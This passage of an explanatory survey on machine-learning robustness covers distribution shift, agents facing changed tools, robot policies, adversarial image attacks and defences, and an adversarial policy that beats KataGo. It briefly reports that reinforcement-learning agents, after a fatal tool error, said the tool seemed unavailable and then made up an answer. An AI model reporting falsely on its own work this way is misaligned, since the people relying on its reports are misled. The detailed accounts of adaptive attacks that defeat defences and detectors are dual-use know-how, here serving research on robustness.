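The effect could account for almost all of the 7 points of effective robustness in the example above. Suppose a fifth of the shifted test images have near-copies in the training data, and the model is right on 95% of those. To score 70% overall, it needs to be right on only 64% of the remaining images, which is close to the 63% the curve predicted.

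Checking for this requires access to the training data. *Multimodal Deep Learning* notes that OpenAI did not release CLIP's training data, so outsiders had to rely on the company's own analysis of the overlap. Researchers who have the data can use a trained network to turn every image into a list of features, then measure how close each test image's features are to those of the nearest training image. Test images that are very close to a training image are hardly out of distribution.

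In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), researchers used this measure to remove every training image that was more similar to the test sets than ImageNet's own images were, then trained CLIP-style models on the rest. These models lost little accuracy and remained far more robust than ImageNet-trained models with the same ordinary accuracy. Close matches with the test images therefore cannot explain most of CLIP's robustness.

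This is strong evidence against simple copying, but the training data may still cover the test's style. Removing sketches of dogs that resemble the test sketches may leave plenty of sketches of chairs and bridges, from which a model can learn how drawings differ from photographs. It would then recognise a sketched dog by combining a familiar style with a familiar object. That is real generalisation, of the kind Bengio wanted for new combinations of known parts, but it does not show that the model can handle a style absent from the web.

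Li and colleagues found that CLIP did much worse in such cases. They adapted CLIP models to new tasks until the models did well, sometimes almost perfectly, and then applied shifts that were rare in CLIP's original training data. Even a very mild shift could reduce CLIP's accuracy disproportionately compared with models trained from scratch. Further training on the troublesome shift made the models much more robust in general. CLIP's robustness therefore did not automatically extend to every task it learned later.

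More recent tests have also found that broad training helps unevenly. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) examined models that faced several shifts at once. Training on a large general dataset beforehand raised the average score of ResNet50, a widely used network, from 60 to 83 on datasets in which the researchers controlled the shifts, and from 53 to 68 on real-world datasets. Foundation models also did well on the controlled datasets but were often less effective on the real-world ones, where several natural shifts may occur together unnoticed. Spurious correlations remained harder to handle than the other shifts, even when several of the others occurred together.

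A further complication for language models is that new prompts may be harder as well as different. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) separates the two effects by dividing real user prompts into 192 pairs of familiar and shifted datasets, then comparing models fine-tuned on the familiar prompts with "oracle" models fine-tuned on the shifted ones. If the oracle does much better on the shifted prompts, the shift is the cause of the other model's poor performance, whereas equally poor results mean that the prompts are hard.

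### When a model can learn a new kind of task from examples

Language models can often work out a task from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to their parameters. This ability, called *in-context learning*, is one of the main reasons to think that a single model could handle tasks nobody trained it for. But when a model has been trained on much of the web, it is hard to know whether a task is new to it.

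Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, avoided this problem by training small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) on artificial tasks, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. Each task was a hidden list of ten weights, $w$. The model saw a series of examples, each consisting of ten input numbers $x$ and the output

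$$y = w^{\top}x$$

and had to predict the output for a new input. Every list of weights had length 1, so the tasks formed the surface of a sphere in ten dimensions. The angle between two points on the sphere shows how much the tasks differ. At 180°, every weight has the opposite sign.

The researchers chose one point as the pole and drew the training tasks only from within an angle $\phi$ of it. They trained 12 models, with $\phi$ ranging from 15° to 180°, and tested each on tasks from all over the sphere. When $\phi$ was below about 120°, the models did well on new tasks inside the training region but worse outside it. Above about 120°, they did almost equally well everywhere, including on tasks nearly opposite the pole. When the researchers added noise to the outputs, the threshold rose to about 135°.

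The result is surprising because a statistically ideal learner would have failed on tasks outside the training region. A Bayesian learner whose prior matched the training distribution would give those tasks zero probability, so its solution would stay inside the region however many examples it was given. The transformers solved tasks from the rest of the sphere only because they had fitted the training distribution less exactly.

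With few examples, the models trained on narrow regions predicted more accurately than ordinary least squares, the standard method for fitting such weights, as long as the task came from their own region. They needed fewer examples because they had already learned which weights were likely. A developer who selects models by how few examples they need on familiar tasks might therefore reject the ones that generalise.

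The models solved tasks outside their training data, and hidden overlap cannot explain this, but they did so reliably only after training had covered most of the possible tasks. In ten dimensions, the points within 120° of the pole make up about 94% of the sphere's surface. A model trained on the nearer half of the sphere, with $\phi$ at 90°, still did worse on the other half. The threshold stayed near 120° in three dimensions, where that region covers 75% of the surface.

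Both the variety and the number of tasks mattered. A further 480 training runs varied the number of distinct training tasks from 4 to 2,048. Models trained on very few tasks memorised them and failed on new ones even inside the training region. Increasing the network's depth from two layers to ten did not lower the threshold, so at least in this setting, a larger model did not make up for less varied data.

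Goddard and colleagues found similar thresholds in a classification task and some non-linear tasks. They also cite other researchers' experiments in which transformers mostly failed when the rule connecting the examples to the answer changed, even after diverse training. Translation, tax law and joke-writing have no obvious positions on a sphere, so developers cannot use the experiment to work out how much variety a language model needs.

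### Agents in unfamiliar games

An agent in a new environment can gather its own examples by acting. DeepMind's XLand project of 2021 trained agents on a huge range of computer-generated games and tested them on games held back from training. A year later, DeepMind's Gato used one network to play Atari games, caption images and stack blocks with a robot arm, but this showed more about how many known tasks one network could learn than about how it would handle unfamiliar ones. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) still lists poor generalisation to environments where an agent has no experience among the limits of current systems.

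The clearest recent test of this ability comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes reasoning puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), most attempts at the foundation's first benchmark scored below 20% for five years, until 2024. The first two versions used static puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report written before the third version came out, says that the third would also require exploration, planning, memory and working out the goal.

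*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the finished benchmark, a set of turn-based environments that resemble simple video games but come without instructions. An agent has to try things, work out what counts as winning, learn how the environment responds to its actions and plan an efficient solution. The environments use no language and no outside knowledge, so a model cannot succeed by recalling facts. The score depends on how efficiently the agent acts compared with people. Human testers could solve every environment.

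Frontier AI systems scored below 1% on the benchmark when it came out in March 2026, but this does not show a lasting limit. AI systems also did poorly on the foundation's first benchmark for years, yet *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* reports that the winner of the foundation's 2024 competition, which restricted computing resources, scored 55.5%.

Even a model with a high score may not be able to handle new environments in general. The foundation released a preview in July 2025, so developers could study the format before the full release and train on similar games. A game can therefore be new to a model even though its style is familiar. The benchmark also lets agents learn by trial and error, where a wrong move only makes them less efficient, whereas a doctor or a driver has much less freedom to experiment.

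### Tools that change after training

Many current agents work by calling software tools, such as a map search or a calculator. These tools change over time as companies rename functions, withdraw them, or alter what they return. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a simulated set of tools for looking up places and doing calculations, then tested what happened when they changed the tools.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, was trained in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to copy successful demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, it tried tasks and received rewards for correct answers in the right format. With both methods, it succeeded on nearly every task while the tools stayed the same.

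The researchers then changed the users' requests, the tools and the tools' responses. Some requests became vague or contained irrelevant details. A tool with a familiar name might have a new description that forbade its use, or a function that used to multiply by 0.5 might now multiply by 0.1. In other tests, the researchers reversed the order of two tools, so that the model needed the result of tool B before it could use tool A. A tool could also return a notice that it was obsolete, with the name of its replacement, or fail with a fatal error that made the task impossible.

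The table gives results for the hardest test of each type. The first three columns of numbers show the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to the unchanged tools. The last shows how often the model correctly refused an impossible task. The rows below "Ordinary demonstrations" give the results after the researchers added disturbances to the training data.

| Training | Familiar tool forbidden | Tool replaced | Order reversed | Correct refusals (%) |
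|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | −29.8 | −8.5 | −8.5 | 12.2 |
| Ordinary demonstrations | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2 |
| With unexpected responses | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7 |
| With fatal errors | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2 |
| With altered tool names and descriptions | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1 |
| With all three disturbances | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6 |

Training on ordinary demonstrations made the model more brittle. Some of the larger losses may have occurred because the trained model started with higher accuracy, but that does not explain why refusals almost disappeared. The demonstrations contained only tasks that the model could complete, so it never saw an example of stopping. When a tool returned an instruction to use a replacement, the model often continued as though the original call had worked.

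To correct this, Lv and colleagues took successful demonstrations, inserted a disturbance and showed the right way to continue. Most of the losses disappeared when these disturbed examples made up 30% of the training data. They generated the disturbances without using the specific variations in the test set, but the kinds of disturbance still overlapped, since the unexpected responses used in training included tools that pointed to a replacement. In the table, each addition worked best on the failure it resembled. Training on fatal errors taught the model to refuse but did little for replaced tools, while training on unexpected responses helped with replaced tools but did little to teach refusal.

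Most of this improvement seems to come from adding the test conditions to the training data. The altered names and descriptions are an exception, because they also greatly reduced the loss when the order of the tools was reversed, although these examples did not teach the model about reversed orders. According to Lv and colleagues, the model could no longer rely on memorised names and had to use the descriptions. Well-chosen variety in the training data can therefore help a model handle changes that the data does not contain.

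Reinforcement learning produced agents that coped better with misleading names and usually switched when told to use another tool. They still did much worse when the order was reversed, and they rarely refused impossible tasks. After a fatal error, they often wrote that the tool seemed unavailable and then made up an answer, which is not surprising because the training rewarded correct answers and never rewarded stopping. These results come from one small 2024 model and fairly simple tasks, so they are better evidence about the effects of the training methods than about what the largest models can do now.

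### Robots with new objects, lighting and instructions

*Toward Unified Robot Learning*, a survey by Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues (2026), still lists out-of-distribution generalisation among the field's open challenges. Robot data is expensive because somebody has to operate a physical robot to produce it, so a developer with a limited budget has to decide which tasks are worth demonstrating.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied that decision in *RoboGene*. When people chose the tasks, simple actions such as picking things up and putting them down made up more than 40% of the set. RoboGene counts how often it has used each setting, object and skill, and favours the least used. A language model then drafts a task from them, and further checks reject tasks that the robot could not perform. The resulting tasks used 108 of 118 possible skills.

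The researchers trained a separate $\pi_0$ robot policy on 300 tasks from each source. They then gave each policy 50 demonstrations of each of five new two-armed tasks, such as hanging up cups, and tested it with new objects, different backgrounds, distracting items, altered lighting and reworded instructions. They ran 300 physical trials per task, 60 for each type of change. The policy trained on RoboGene's tasks succeeded 40.2% of the time, compared with 19.0% for the policy trained on tasks designed by people. Policies trained on tasks that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote without RoboGene's sampling and checks succeeded 15.8% and 17.8% of the time, respectively.

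The amount of data cannot explain the difference, because every source supplied the same number of tasks. Greater variety probably explains much of it, although RoboGene's checks also made its tasks clearer and more feasible than those of the two language models. But even the best policy failed in about six trials out of ten. Its success rate ranged from 67% on the easiest task to 21% on the hardest, well below what most people would accept from a household robot.

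The benchmark *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (October 2026) tests several robot policies before and after a shift in conditions. The policies succeeded in between 63.8% and 98.5% of trials under normal conditions, and all did substantially worse when conditions changed. FastWAM did better than $\pi_{0.5}$ under normal conditions (97.8% against 93.3%) but slightly worse when the changes occurred during operation (70.1% against 73.8%). Ordinary accuracy was a good guide to robustness for the image classifiers of 2020 and 2021, but a developer who used it to choose between these two policies would have picked the less robust one.

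The type of change mattered even more. All the policies succeeded more than 46% of the time in one test with altered instructions, but in a test that changed how the robot's actions were carried out, two of them, OpenVLA-OFT and $\pi_0$, succeeded in 0.0% and 5.0% of trials. A plausible reason is that broad data helps most with the kinds of variation it contains. Policies of this kind build on models trained on text and images from the web, which include many ways of phrasing a request but no record of how a particular robot arm responds to a command.

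### Do tools and searches change the problem?

Wang and colleagues argue that a model will be unable to handle some inputs however much developers train it. Let $\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon$ be the set of inputs that a model could handle with an error of at most $\varepsilon$ after some practical adjustment to its parameters. They call the boundary of this set the *parameter coverage ceiling*. Questions about yesterday's news lie beyond it. This part of the argument is nearly true by definition, whatever the model's scale.

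Their other main example is exact arithmetic with very long numbers. This argument is weaker because it relies on experiments with models from 2023 and on informal appeals to theory. A later model might do such calculations correctly by writing out more steps.

If a system can also use outside resources, such as a search engine, a calculator or a human expert, the inputs within its reach become

$$\mathcal{R}^{\text{agent}}_\varepsilon = \mathcal{R}_\varepsilon \cup \mathcal{R}^{\text{ext}}_\varepsilon$$

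where $\mathcal{R}^{\text{ext}}_\varepsilon$ contains the inputs that some use of those resources would solve. The enlarged set can never be smaller than the original one. Wang and colleagues describe this result as "tautological by design", and it says only that a suitable sequence of actions exists. The system still has to find it.

Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose a model can answer 70 out of 100 questions by itself and another 20 with a search engine, so 90 are within reach. If it searches for only half of those 20, it gains 10 correct answers. If it also searches needlessly on 10 questions it would have got right, and the results mislead it each time, it loses 10 and finishes with 70, the same score as without the search engine.

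Wang and colleagues recognise this, so they define an agentic system strictly. The system must diagnose how an input is unfamiliar, choose between different responses, be able to use something outside the model, and check the result and try again if necessary. A program that searches before every answer does not qualify. They do not claim that any existing system fully meets the definition, and they report no experiments of their own. Their evidence is that techniques with some of these features have helped, particularly on harder questions.

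They also concede that searches can return the wrong document and that errors can build up over several steps, but reply that such failures are easier to notice. A person can inspect a retrieved document or check a calculator's output, whereas a model that invents a fact may give no sign of it. This advantage depends on somebody checking, so it is smaller when an agent carries out hundreds of steps without supervision. It is also smaller when an agent reports the error and then invents an answer, as Lv and colleagues' agents did.

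Those agents also face distribution shifts from their tools, because a search engine or a calculator can change after the agent has learned to use it. Wang and colleagues call for benchmarks that test whether a system recognises a shift and responds to it sensibly. These benchmarks would label each input by the training stage in which it would have been unfamiliar, and would score the system's choice of response as well as its final answer.

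## How do adversarial attacks work, and what does training against them achieve?

A new camera or a renamed tool causes errors by accident, whereas an attacker deliberately searches for inputs that cause them. Researchers have studied such attacks most closely in image classifiers, where an attack can consist of small changes to pixel values and anyone can check whether a person would notice them.

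### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change $r$ that would produce a chosen wrong label $l$. They did this by minimising

$$c\,|r| + \text{loss}(x+r,\; l)$$

while keeping every pixel within its valid range. The first term keeps the change small, the second makes the wrong label more likely, and $c$ sets the balance between them. The search worked on every image they tried. With changes that were barely visible, they made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label a series of unrelated photographs "ostrich".

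Random changes reduced accuracy far less. On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, adversarial changes with a typical size of about 0.06 cut some networks' accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for a person to read, yet accuracy was still 51%. A developer who tested the networks with random noise would have had little warning of this weakness.

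Some of the altered images also fooled networks they had not been made for. In one case, images made to fool one small network caused a 20.3% error rate in another, while somewhat larger random changes caused no errors. This property, called *transfer*, lets an attacker who cannot see inside a system build a substitute, make images that fool it, and use them against the original.

### Small changes that add up

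Researchers at first suspected that neural networks were vulnerable because they were extremely non-linear. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the networks were too linear. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. If an attacker can change each of $n$ inputs by $\varepsilon$, and the weights have an average size of $m$, the largest possible change in the score is

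$$\varepsilon\, m\, n$$

With 1,000 inputs, weights of size 0.1 and changes of 0.01, an attacker can lower the score by 1.0, which is enough to turn $+0.8$ into $-0.2$ and reverse the answer. The attacker does this by raising inputs with negative weights and lowering those with positive ones. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by $\varepsilon\, m \sqrt{n}$, or about 0.03, so the attack moves it about 32 times as far. For a colour photograph 224 pixels square, which has about 150,000 inputs, the ratio is nearly 390.

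A neural network's loss is not a linear function of its input, but its gradient shows which way to change each pixel to increase the loss. The *fast gradient sign method* changes every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in that direction:

$$x^{adv} = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(f(x), y)\big)$$

This attack needs only one gradient calculation. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, it raised a linear classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99% on the task of telling 3s from 7s. A neural network misclassified 89.4% of altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

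The success of this attack does not prove the linear explanation. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined together, and the explanation assumes that the image and its altered version lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that the path between them crossed many pieces, and tended to cross more of them than a path in a random direction did. A strictly linear account is therefore wrong, although small changes could still add up if neighbouring pieces had similar slopes.

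Goodfellow and colleagues also pointed out that deep networks, unlike simple linear models, can represent functions that resist these attacks. Ordinary training does not require a network to learn such a function. When Goodfellow and colleagues included attacked images in training, the error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size instead left the error rate between 86% and 90%.

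### One round of adversarial training

A network can learn to resist a one-step attack and still fail against a more thorough one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore trained networks to minimise the worst-case risk under attack, where $S$ is the set of permitted changes:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S}\, \ell(\theta;\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

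For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they allowed each pixel value to change by up to 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. One round of training works as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images and move each one to a random starting point within the bound.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every pixel value by 2 in the direction that increases the loss.
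4. Bring any value that has moved more than 8 from the original back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the attack has taken seven steps.
6. Adjust the network's parameters to reduce its loss on the altered images, using the original labels.

A pixel value that was originally 100 has to stay between 92 and 108. If it starts at 103 and the loss keeps rising with brightness, it moves to 105, then 107, then 109, which step 4 reduces to 108. This attack is called *projected gradient descent* (PGD). After the network changes, the earlier attacks may no longer be the worst ones, so the next round has to find new ones.

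Each round takes seven gradient calculations for the attack and one for the update, about eight times as many as ordinary training. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) identifies this extra computation as an obstacle to using the method on large models.

Danskin's theorem, from optimisation, explains why step 6 makes sense. Under certain conditions, finding the worst input and reducing the loss there reduces the worst-case loss. Real networks do not quite meet these conditions, and PGD may miss the worst input. But when Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses for any one image were very similar. This suggests that gradient-based attacks would rarely do much better, though it cannot rule out a rare, much worse input.

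With ordinary training, a CIFAR-10 network classified 95.2% of unaltered test images correctly. With adversarial training, its accuracy was 87.3% on those images, 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. Very small networks trained against PGD put every image in the same class, while larger ones could fit the more complicated boundary needed for robustness.

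### Why the weakness persists

Ordinary training may produce vulnerable networks because it rewards them for using fragile features. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature $f$ as a number computed from the image. With labels $y = \pm 1$, the feature is *useful* if it correlates with the label, so that $\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)] > 0$. It is *robustly useful* if the correlation survives the worst permitted change:

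$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in S}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A faint texture might be useful for prediction without being robust. ERM does not penalise a model for relying on such a texture, just as it does not penalise reliance on a spurious feature.

Ilyas and colleagues tested this with images that looked mislabelled. For example, they might alter a photograph of a dog very slightly until a standard network classified it as a cat, then label it "cat". They trained a new network only on such images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. When they chose the wrong labels at random, the new network scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%.

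In another version of the experiment, every class had a fixed wrong label, so all dogs might be labelled "cats". A network that learned what dogs visibly look like would call real dogs cats. The new network still scored 43.7%, so something it learned from the tiny changes must also hold for ordinary photographs. The result also helps explain why attacks transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data are likely to learn the same fragile features.

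Not every adversarial example exploits useful features, and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that do not. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one trained network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the fragile features are, reasoning that if they were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many fragile features are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. The mislabelled-image experiment is strong evidence that fragile features contribute to adversarial vulnerability, but it does not show that they are the whole cause.

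A shortage of data may be another cause. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies a simple problem with two classes, where each input is a list of $d$ noisy numbers. To illustrate the difficulty with invented figures, let $d$ be 10,000, and let each number average $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the class, with noise of standard deviation 5. The learner has to discover which sign goes with which class.

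A learner can use the 10,000 numbers in a single example as its weights. On a new input, the score then averages about 10,000 in the right direction, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the answer is almost never wrong. But the individual weights are mostly noise, and on average about four times too large. An attacker who can change every number in the input by 0.5 can therefore move the score by about 20,000, which reverses nearly every answer. If the learner averages 25 examples instead, much of the noise disappears, and the same attack moves the score by only about 5,800, which is too little to reverse the answer.

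Schmidt and colleagues prove that one example can be enough for 99% ordinary accuracy in such a problem, while the number needed for robust accuracy grows roughly in proportion to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$. With substantially fewer examples, no learning algorithm does much better than guessing under attack. They found a similar pattern in experiments, where an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network fitted its training images even under attack but scored only 47% on attacked test images.

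The need for extra data depends on the task. If every input is either $+1$ or $-1$, a system can remove small changes by rounding, and Schmidt and colleagues show that one example can then be enough for robustness too. Handwritten digits are nearly black and white, which may be why researchers made progress on them first. Mądry and colleagues' digit network kept 89.3% accuracy against changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

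Even unlimited data would not help if robustness and ordinary accuracy conflict. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, construct a task with one sturdy feature, which matches the label 95% of the time, and many weak ones that an attacker can reverse. The average of the weak features is right more than 99% of the time. They prove that a classifier with an ordinary error rate of $\delta$ can have a robust accuracy of at most

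$$\frac{0.95}{0.05}\,\delta = 19\,\delta$$

A classifier that is 99% accurate without an attack therefore scores at most 19% under attack, while one that uses only the sturdy feature scores 95% either way.

The reason is that an attacked input looks the same to the classifier as an ordinary input whose sturdy feature is wrong. In 5% of ordinary cases, the sturdy feature is wrong and the weak features are right. A classifier that is 99% accurate must follow the weak features in at least four-fifths of those cases. An attacker creates the same pattern by reversing the weak features when the sturdy feature is right, and the classifier again follows the weak features, which are now wrong.

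*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that this attacker does not produce proper adversarial examples. The objection has some force, because someone who knew the exact probabilities would also assign the altered input to the other class, whereas a slightly altered photograph of a dog still shows a dog. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" to image classification, because images from different classes in standard datasets are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues prove that accuracy and robustness can conflict, but finding out whether they do for photographs requires studying photographs.

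These explanations are compatible. A network could come to rely on fragile features, and learning to do without them could require more data or reduce its accuracy somewhat. Theorists are still trying to establish how widespread the weakness must be, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

### Defences that failed once attackers adapted

Many defences made attacks harder to find without removing the errors. Gradient attacks such as PGD follow the slope of the loss, so a defence can stop them by making the slope useless. For instance, a developer might round every pixel value before the image enters the network. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD can't use it to determine how to change the pixel. But a slightly larger change can still push the value over a rounding threshold and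 cause a mistake.

An *adaptive attack* is designed for a particular defence. If the defence includes a rounding step, the attacker can calculate gradients as if that step were absent, then apply the resulting changes to the real system. If the defence adds randomness, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes these methods and cites a study in which Florian Tramèr and others broke several defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. Developers may miss the best attack on their own system because they have to think of it first, and they have less incentive than an attacker to keep looking.

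A test with a fixed attack gives an *upper bound* on robust accuracy. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 pixel values, and each can take up to 17 levels within the usual limit on changes, so it has up to about $10^{3780}$ permitted versions. If an attack finds one that the network misclassifies, the network is not robust on that photograph. If it finds none, another attack might still succeed.

### What RobustBench measures

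RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests every model in the same way. Its standard test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier ones. Two are forms of PGD that set their step sizes automatically, one searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, and one uses only the model's outputs, so it still works when gradients are useless. Croce and colleagues exclude models with zero gradients, random components or an optimisation procedure run on each input, because no standard test is reliable for them. They also invite adaptive attacks, and the leaderboard records each model's lowest accuracy under any attack.

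The table gives CIFAR-10 results from RobustBench as of April 2026, for attacks that change each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78 | 0.0 |
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| Larger network from 2020, no extra data | 85.29 | 57.14 |
| The same network with extra data | 91.10 | 65.87 |
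| Best model, with 300 million synthetic images | 93.68 | 73.71 |

An attacker can still make the best model misclassify about a fifth of the images it would otherwise get right. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the leading model scores 75.22% on ordinary images and RobustBench lists its accuracy under attack as 42.66%.

The CIFAR-10 results support Schmidt and colleagues' claim about data, because extra images raised the same network's robust accuracy by almost nine points. They also make a severe conflict between robust and ordinary accuracy look less likely, since both rose together. The best model's ordinary accuracy is only about one point below the ordinarily trained model's. This comparison slightly favours adversarial training, because the ordinarily trained model did not have 300 million extra images.

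Some entries show how much the choice of attack matters. Three published defences have ordinary accuracies between 89% and 94% but score below 0.3% under attack. In 2024, researchers added an operation to the network that now leads the table, and the modified version scored 75.28% against AutoAttack. An attack adapted to the new operation reduced this to 73.10%, below the original network's score.

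*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack, the standard test, is unrealistically strong because even simple detectors can spot nearly all the images it alters. Such detectors could stop a careless attacker, but an attacker who knew about them would try to avoid detection, which AutoAttack does not do. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had already bypassed ten detection methods in 2017, so a high detection rate against a fixed attack is weak evidence of security.

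### What a certified guarantee covers

A *certificate* is a proof that no permitted change can alter a model's answer to a particular input. In the linear example above, the worst possible attack moved the score by 1.0, so an input with a score of $+1.5$ is safe from every attack within the bound, including attacks that nobody has invented. The worst attack would lower a score of $+0.6$ to $-0.4$, which changes the answer.

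Deep networks are harder to certify because calculating their robust accuracy exactly is generally infeasible. Developers often calculate a range for each layer's outputs instead, using the ranges from one layer to calculate those of the next. If no wrong class can overtake the right one anywhere in the final ranges, the answer is certified. However, the ranges may include combinations of outputs that could never occur. For example, if two units both equal $x$, their difference is always zero, but a method that tracks only each unit's range, from $-1$ to $1$, will give their difference a range of $-2$ to $2$. The method may therefore fail to certify an input that is safe.

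Certified accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly with a certificate, is thus a lower bound on robust accuracy. One CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has a certified accuracy of 32.24%, while attacks reduce its measured accuracy to 32.64%. Its true robust accuracy must lie in the unusually narrow range between these figures, though its ordinary accuracy is only 44.73%. The leading model is much more accurate, but its 73.71% is only the lowest accuracy to which attacks have reduced it so far.

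A certificate covers one model, one input and one set of changes. It does not show that the original answer was right. A tumour classifier could have a certificate for a slide it has misdiagnosed, which would prove only that the small changes covered by the certificate do not alter the wrong diagnosis.

### Attacks outside the bound

Croce and colleagues call robustness to small pixel changes "necessary but not sufficient". Mądry and colleagues' digit-recognition network lost accuracy sharply when the changes were slightly larger than those it was trained on.

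Many harmless-looking changes fall outside the bound. Shifting a photograph by one pixel can change the values along every sharp edge by far more than 8, though a person would hardly notice. A small sticker changes only a few pixels, but by a large amount. Robustness gained by training against one kind of attack can carry over to some others. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, found that changes to the network and its training improved robustness to attacks bounded by other measures of pixel change even more than to attacks bounded by the measure used in training. All of these attacks were still bounded changes to pixels, so the result does not show that a model would resist a sticker or a rotation.

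A generalist system also accepts inputs for which nobody has a good way to measure how small a change is. Deleting the word "not" from a request reverses its meaning, while a complete paraphrase may preserve it. Attackers also do not have to start with an innocent input. The opponent that beat the Go program KataGo used legal moves on an ordinary board, which no limit on pixel changes would have excluded.

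## Do more capable general systems resist attack better?

If attacks exploit gaps in what a system has learnt, a system that has learnt more should have fewer gaps. Rish (2024) took roughly this view in *The AI Scaling Revolution and the Future of Intelligence*. She described how training much larger models on much more data had brought progress on one machine-learning problem after another, and added briefly that robustness "in a sense is improved by scaling the systems".

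In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, FAR.AI's researchers doubt that this will be enough and suggest that worst-case performance may keep lagging behind average performance. They accept that capability often helps, since pre-training on broad data makes image classifiers more robust. But they think that if making a system more robust reduces its accuracy, the most capable systems at any given time may be especially vulnerable. Much of their evidence comes from Go.

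### A superhuman Go program with a blind spot

Go players take turns placing stones on a board and capture a group of stones by surrounding it. KataGo is a Go program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The network suggests moves and estimates who will win. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Researchers measure its search in "visits", and more visits make it stronger.

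*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacker program trained to beat KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network but had no access to its parameters. It played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones as its win rate rose. While searching for moves, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

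The first attacker won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It tricked KataGo into passing, then ended the game while ahead on points. The researchers then gave KataGo a rule against passing too early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the modified version.

A new attacker trained against the modified version found a more serious weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before the capture. With 4,096 visits per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players, the original version lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. With ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training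 KataGo.

The attacker plays Go so badly that even amateurs beat it, and its strategy is simple enough for a person to copy. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the study, beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games without further help from a computer, according to Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*. Wang and colleagues report that their Go expert won after giving a KataGo program a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

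By contrast, the world's top player, Shin Jin-seo, had a two-stone head start when he beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) quotes him as saying that he still couldn't be confident of winning consistently with that head start. We can't tell from his match whether the old weakness survives in current versions, but it does show that an opponent can gain much more from knowing a weakness than from playing well.

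### Why skill at Go did not prevent it

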